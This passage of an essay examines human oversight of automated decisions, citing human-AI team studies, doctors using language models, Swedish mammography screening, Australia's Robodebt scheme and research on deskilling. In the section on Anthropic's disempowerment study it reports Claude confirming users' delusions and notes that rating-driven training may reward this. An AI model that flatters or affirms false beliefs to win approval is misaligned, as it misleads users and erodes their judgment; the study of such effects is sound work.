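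The average combines two kinds of task with different results. When people chose among fixed options, the human-machine combination performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it performed 0.19 standard deviations better, though with only 34 results the gain could be due to chance.

The relative skill of the two parties mattered more. One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks:

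| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who knew birds could tell when the AI was wrong and used it for the cases they found hard, while people who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one had no good way to decide when to overrule it. This fits the larger pattern, in which human-AI combinations did better than either the human or the AI alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

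The experiments mostly used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and machines handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and other features of the studies might explain it.

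These results are evidence against the assumption that a person and a machine will automatically correct each other. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight consists largely of theory and of controlled studies with mostly artificial tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about what happens in a benefits office.

### Doctors with newer models

Studies of doctors come closer to real work. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave doctors either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

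Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then showed them an AI assistant's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher than they did by accepting every answer.

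In some cases, doctors had the right answer before the assistant offered a wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the citations supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when a citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that evidence chosen by the machine is a poor check on the machine. The benefits official who reads the system's summary of the clinic letters is in much the same position.

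Doctors also ignored good advice in *First, do NOHARM*, a randomised study by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025). In it, 101 American generalists wrote treatment plans for cases they would normally refer to a specialist. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The doctors often left out useful recommendations from the model. If they had added all of these to their own ideas, the plans would have outscored both the doctors and the model as they had used it. The doctors knew things the model had missed, but they had difficulty combining that knowledge with the model's advice.

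Wu and colleagues also had AI models check one another's recommendations, which reduced potential harm if the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams that combined models from different companies did better than teams of models from one company, probably because their models made different mistakes.

The evidence from courts is a little more encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research showing that some judges outperform an algorithm's recommendations. A benefits office would want to find the reviewers who can do the same and give them the difficult files.

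### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for combining people and machines comes from breast-cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on a randomised trial of almost 106,000 Swedish women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the other, an AI system sent riskier scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists look for cancers.

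Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no more false alarms. The AI group also had slightly fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per thousand women against 1.76), though that difference could be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports earlier results from the trial, which showed 44% less reading work in the AI group.

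The trial can't show how well the AI would have done alone, because a radiologist read every scan. The radiologists may have caught cancers that the AI had rated as low risk. They may also have dismissed real cancers that the AI had flagged, and it might have done better without them. The trial also doesn't separate the benefit of using AI to sort the scans from the benefit of using it to help read them.

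The earlier trial by Dembrower and colleagues, in which the AI and the radiologists read scans independently, did estimate how much a radiologist adds to the AI. For every 100 cancers that two radiologists found, one radiologist with the AI found 104 and the AI alone found 98. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so adding the radiologist may have led to a few more cancers being found, or none. The AI was not entirely alone, because a panel discussed the scans it flagged.

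The Swedish arrangement still has an advantage over the usual review. The radiologists spent their time on the highest-risk cases and looked at the scans themselves, whereas the benefits official sees a summary of a claimant's back problem.

### Robodebt

Australia removed human reviewers from its process for claiming back welfare payments. Between 2015 and 2019, its government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, that compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly totals their employers had given the tax office.

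The mistake was simple arithmetic. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. In this invented example the full benefit is $550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Robodebt would have spread his $26,000 evenly over the year:

| Each fortnight out of work | Actual income | Averaged income |
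|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights he would seem to owe $5,525, and the government added a 10% penalty to such debts. He owed nothing, because the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that many people on benefits were not in that position, including students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

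*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the official inquiry's overview, explains that data-matching was already in use before Robodebt, when compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply exact figures. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. By late January 2017, 76% of people who had used the online system had debts based on averaging.

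The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million, according to the federal judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. He approved a further $475 million in compensation in June 2026 and noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

The royal commission called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission also called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". This is true, but having staff handle each case would not have been enough to prevent the harm. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data if nobody replied. An official who divided a yearly income of $26,000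 by 26 fortnights would have got the same wrong answer as the computer. The older checks worked because officers found out what people had earned.

Some people did see the problem with the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Tribunal members rejected it in numerous individual cases, as Beach notes, but the government kept using it for everyone else.

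### What a reviewer needs

An official can improve on an automated benefits decision only if she has time to look into the claim. If the office doesn't have time to do this for every claim, it can choose which ones she sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on how competent they are. The official should see the claims about which the system is least certain. She should also see a random sample of the rest, because the system could be quite certain about a claim only because it never saw a physiotherapist's notes.

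She also needs information that didn't come through the machine. She could telephone the woman, or read the original letters and write down her own view before she sees the score, although this takes longer. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, says that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve their work with algorithms.

The power to overrule the system does little by itself, since American judges have it and often use it badly. But the rest is useless without it. An official whose manager questions every disagreement with the system but never an agreement has the power only formally.

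A human reviewer has to find out when she was wrong, or she can't learn which of her doubts to trust. Her office also has to find out when it was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials. It also wanted agencies to publish the rules behind automated decisions and give people a clear way to seek review.

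Sometimes no reviewer can meet these conditions. A drone operator with eight seconds and a grainy picture has neither time nor independent information, and better training would not give her either. In such cases, the argument for a reviewer based on accuracy fails, and if she adds more errors than she removes, accuracy becomes a reason to remove her from the decision.

The reasons for human review that don't depend on accuracy still hold, but a hurried reviewer doesn't satisfy them either, because she hasn't really judged the claim and can't defend the refusal. A society that cares about answerability, or about role-reversibility (that whoever judges a claim could one day be making one), could have officials decide fewer cases in full, or let everyone the machine refuses appeal to an official who has an hour to consider the case. Parliament can set the system's rules or withdraw it without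 anyone reviewing individual claims.

If an office can't provide real review, it should at least say that a machine made the decision. The woman would then know that nobody had considered her bad weeks and that she could raise them on appeal.

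## Whether relying on machines weakens people's own judgment

An appeal to an official does little good if the official no longer knows how to judge a claim. Some people expect this to happen as machines take over more decisions. In their view, people keep their judgment by using it, so an office that hands its claims to a system gradually loses the ability to judge claims itself, even though it still has the legal power to switch the system off.

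This prediction assumes that judgment needs practice to stay sharp, that delegation reduces practice, and that the loss is hard to reverse. Any of these assumptions could be false. People who learned to ride a bicycle can usually still ride after ten years without practice. An official who no longer sorts simple claims may spend the time on difficult ones and get better at them. And if an official who was out of practice could recover her skill in a fortnight, the office would have to plan for two weeks of poorer work, but the loss wouldn't be permanent.

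### Three officials

Suppose that for five years the benefits office has used a system that recommends how to decide claims. One official, who decided claims alone for fifteen years before that, now often fails to notice when a doctor's letter describes only a good week. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for this kind of loss. It uses "never-skilling" for cases like that of a second official, who joined last spring and has never decided a claim without a score on the screen. A third official could still judge a claim well if asked, but he no longer thinks to try.

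Researchers would need a different test for each official. They could compare the veteran's work with her own earlier work, but they would have to compare the newcomer's with that of people who trained without the system. The third official would pass any examination, because he would be asked to use his judgment. To detect his problem, researchers would have to watch how he handles an ordinary file when the recommendation is wrong.

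The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the worry to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts. Vallor argues that moral skills, such as noticing that someone is suffering and judging what would help, likewise need repeated practice. If robots take over the care of old and sick people, relatives may get too little practice to become good at caring. She calls this moral deskilling, though she thinks technology could also make people more skilled, depending on how they design and use it.

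Better machines would make moral deskilling worse, since a robot that nursed perfectly would give relatives no reason to step in. Whether people lose moral skill this way is a factual question, but the best-known experiments have tested skills that are easier to score, such as finding growths in a bowel or mistakes in a program.

### Endoscopists after months with AI

The most cited evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that highlights possible adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of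 the 648 they did without it in the three months after.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a 6% drop in clinicians' ability to detect tumours, but the drop was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

The software may not have caused it. Nobody randomly chose which doctors would get the software, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI. That was nearly twice as many as in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the finding as a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but does not confirm it.

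A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. The difference between before and after could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points, so a drop as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

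The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Afterwards their rate was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. These doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, too few to say much about any of those three.

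The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it. Perhaps they hardly relied on it, so removing it had little effect on them. If the Polish doctors relied on it more, both results could be right, but neither study measured reliance directly. So far, one study suggests that experts can lose a skill within months, and another did not find this.

### Programmers learning a new tool

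There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people learning something in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant, built on the older model GPT-4o, that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

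The programmers with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and those without it about 65%. (Shen and Tamkin put the difference at 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, but the groups differed by 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%.) The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had more errors of their own to fix. Half of them ran into at least three during the tasks, while a typical programmer with the assistant ran into one. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their exchanges with it.

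Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those with the assistant by how they used it:

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
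| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well anyway. These groups are also tiny. Only access to the assistant was assigned at random, so the results don't establish that AI does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things.

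Even that comparison covers only about an hour. The programmers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it at work. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which can do a whole task with little human involvement. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. How much this matters also depends on whether programmers still need the skill. If they are supposed to check what the machine writes, the skill they need most is finding errors.

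### When people learn with AI

Other learners have used AI without measurable harm. In an experiment reported in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), 69 children and teenagers new to programming learned Python, half of them with a code generator called Codex. While they had Codex, they finished more of each task, made fewer errors and took a little over half the time. On later tests without it, they did about as well as the others. A week afterwards they did slightly better, though this difference could be due to chance.

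After each task with Codex, the beginners had to modify code by hand, so they couldn't get through the course without working out what the code did. The programmers learning Trio could paste in an answer and move on. If this difference explains the results, learning depends on whether the learner still has to think at some point, and a course or an employer can arrange that. The explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in the learners' age, the length of training and the difficulty of the material.

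AI can also give people the confidence to try things. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) describes developers who became more willing to use unfamiliar tools because AI could help them. Some were still uncomfortable applying what they had learned on their own, and many found it harder to understand a new technology through AI. This confidence is useful, but it is not evidence of skill, because it may come from expecting the assistant's help.

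In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same account of autonomy as Prunkl, one of the report's two lead writers, but add that authenticity and agency both depend on competence. They mention a study of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more rated their own critical-thinking habits lower. This could mean that AI use weakens critical thinking, or that people who think less critically are quicker to use AI. The study also didn't test how well anyone reasoned. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI may reduce competence in some settings, and that researchers can't yet tell a short period of adjustment from a lasting change.

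### Handing over judgment in conversation

People also ask chatbots whether to leave a partner or what to say to their mother. No exam can score the answers to such questions, so researchers have studied the conversations instead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

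They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they graded as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary gives the frequency of severe cases:

| What could go wrong | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
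|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | A user relies on Claude for moral judgments in general | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user leaves decisions in many parts of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of one in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

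These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations on a four-point scale, and more than 95% of its grades were within one point of a human's, so it could often have confused moderate with severe. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether someone had asked for advice once or had stopped deciding anything for themselves.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who appeared to have acted against their own values gave below-average ratings. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then written things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A company that trained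 its models only to earn good ratings might therefore make the problem worse.

The rated conversations also contained more moderate and severe cases in late 2025 than a year earlier. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have begun to confide more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

In roughly one conversation with Claude in 2,500, the user seemed severely dependent, and some users asked whether to shower or eat first. These findings don't show that talking to Claude weakens anybody's judgment, because people who find such decisions overwhelming may have turned to Claude for that reason. Finding out whether users later become more or less able to decide alone would require following the same people for years.

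Sharma and colleagues also think some lost skills don't matter. In their view, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. She would be if she had lost a skill she needed to see her situation accurately, judge what matters to her, or act on that judgment. This seems right for an individual, but a society that wants to be able to take a decision back from machines also needs some people who can still do the work. A shipping company, for example, might keep a few people who can navigate by the stars in case the satellites fail.

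### What people want to keep

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed people about their willingness to automate 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent considered one randomly chosen task from each area. They were relatively willing to delegate communication and travel tasks, and least willing to automate tasks in mental health, physical health and professional work.

The survey separates doing a task from having authority over it. An agent might compare flights, fill in the forms and hold a seat, while the traveller decides whether to buy the ticket. Respondents often favoured arrangements like this in their written answers. Wheeler and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Shao and others, in which workers in 104 American occupations most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought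 necessary.

People who keep the authority to make a decision but delegate the work could gradually lose the skill to do it themselves. Someone who approves an agent's investments every month for ten years may end up with no idea what to do if she disagrees, even though she always had the final say. People who want to keep the authority may therefore need to keep doing some of the work.

These preferences are good evidence of what people value. Worrying about a less fulfilling life was only weakly linked to wanting less automation, but the link suggests that some respondents cared about doing the task themselves, not just about getting it done. It would be hard to justify protecting an activity that nobody wanted to keep.

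But preferences don't settle what to protect. People who had already used AI for a task were keener to automate it, perhaps because it had worked well, or because they had become used to it and forgotten what they had enjoyed about the task. They may also not foresee the effect on their skills, much as some users who sent messages drafted by Claude did not foresee that they would regret it. Some decisions also affect people other than the person who wants to delegate them. An official might be willing to let a system judge every disability claim, but that wouldn't show what the claimants are owed. Where a choice affects only the person making it, her preference should count for much more, and overriding it to preserve her skills would be paternalistic.

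### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would last for years, assign people at random and test them without the machine. No study described here does all three. Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random and tested them without AI, but only for about an hour. The studies of endoscopists lasted for months and tested the doctors unaided, but every doctor eventually got the software, so there was no comparison group.

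Suppose a government randomly assigned 60 benefits offices to three groups of 20. Officials in the first group would decide claims without AI. Those in the second would see the AI's recommendation first, and those in the third would see it only after writing down their own view. Every six months for three years, all the officials would spend a day without AI, judging files for which experienced colleagues had already agreed on the right answers. The researchers would analyse veterans and newcomers separately, since veterans could lose a skill that newcomers might never acquire.

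The number of officials would matter more than the number of files. The Norwegian trial covered more than 5,000 colonoscopies but only 13 doctors, so two or three unusual doctors could have changed the result.

To find out whether officials had lost the habit of judging cases for themselves, the researchers would also have to slip wrong recommendations into ordinary work, with someone ready to correct any wrong decision before a letter went out. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar proposal for "reliance drills", in which organisations check whether their staff depend too much on AI.

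Keeping the comparison group away from AI might be the hardest part. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. Officials with a long queue and a chatbot on their phones would be tempted too. If the system clearly made better decisions, it would also be hard to justify ethically withholding it from claimants for three years.

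If officials who had used the system judged worse without it, the researchers should give them a month of practice and test them again. An office whose staff recovered in that month could still take the decisions back. If the staff had not recovered after a year, or if newcomers had never learned to decide claims themselves and the veterans who could have taught them had retired, switching off the system would leave claimants waiting for officials who did not know how to decide.
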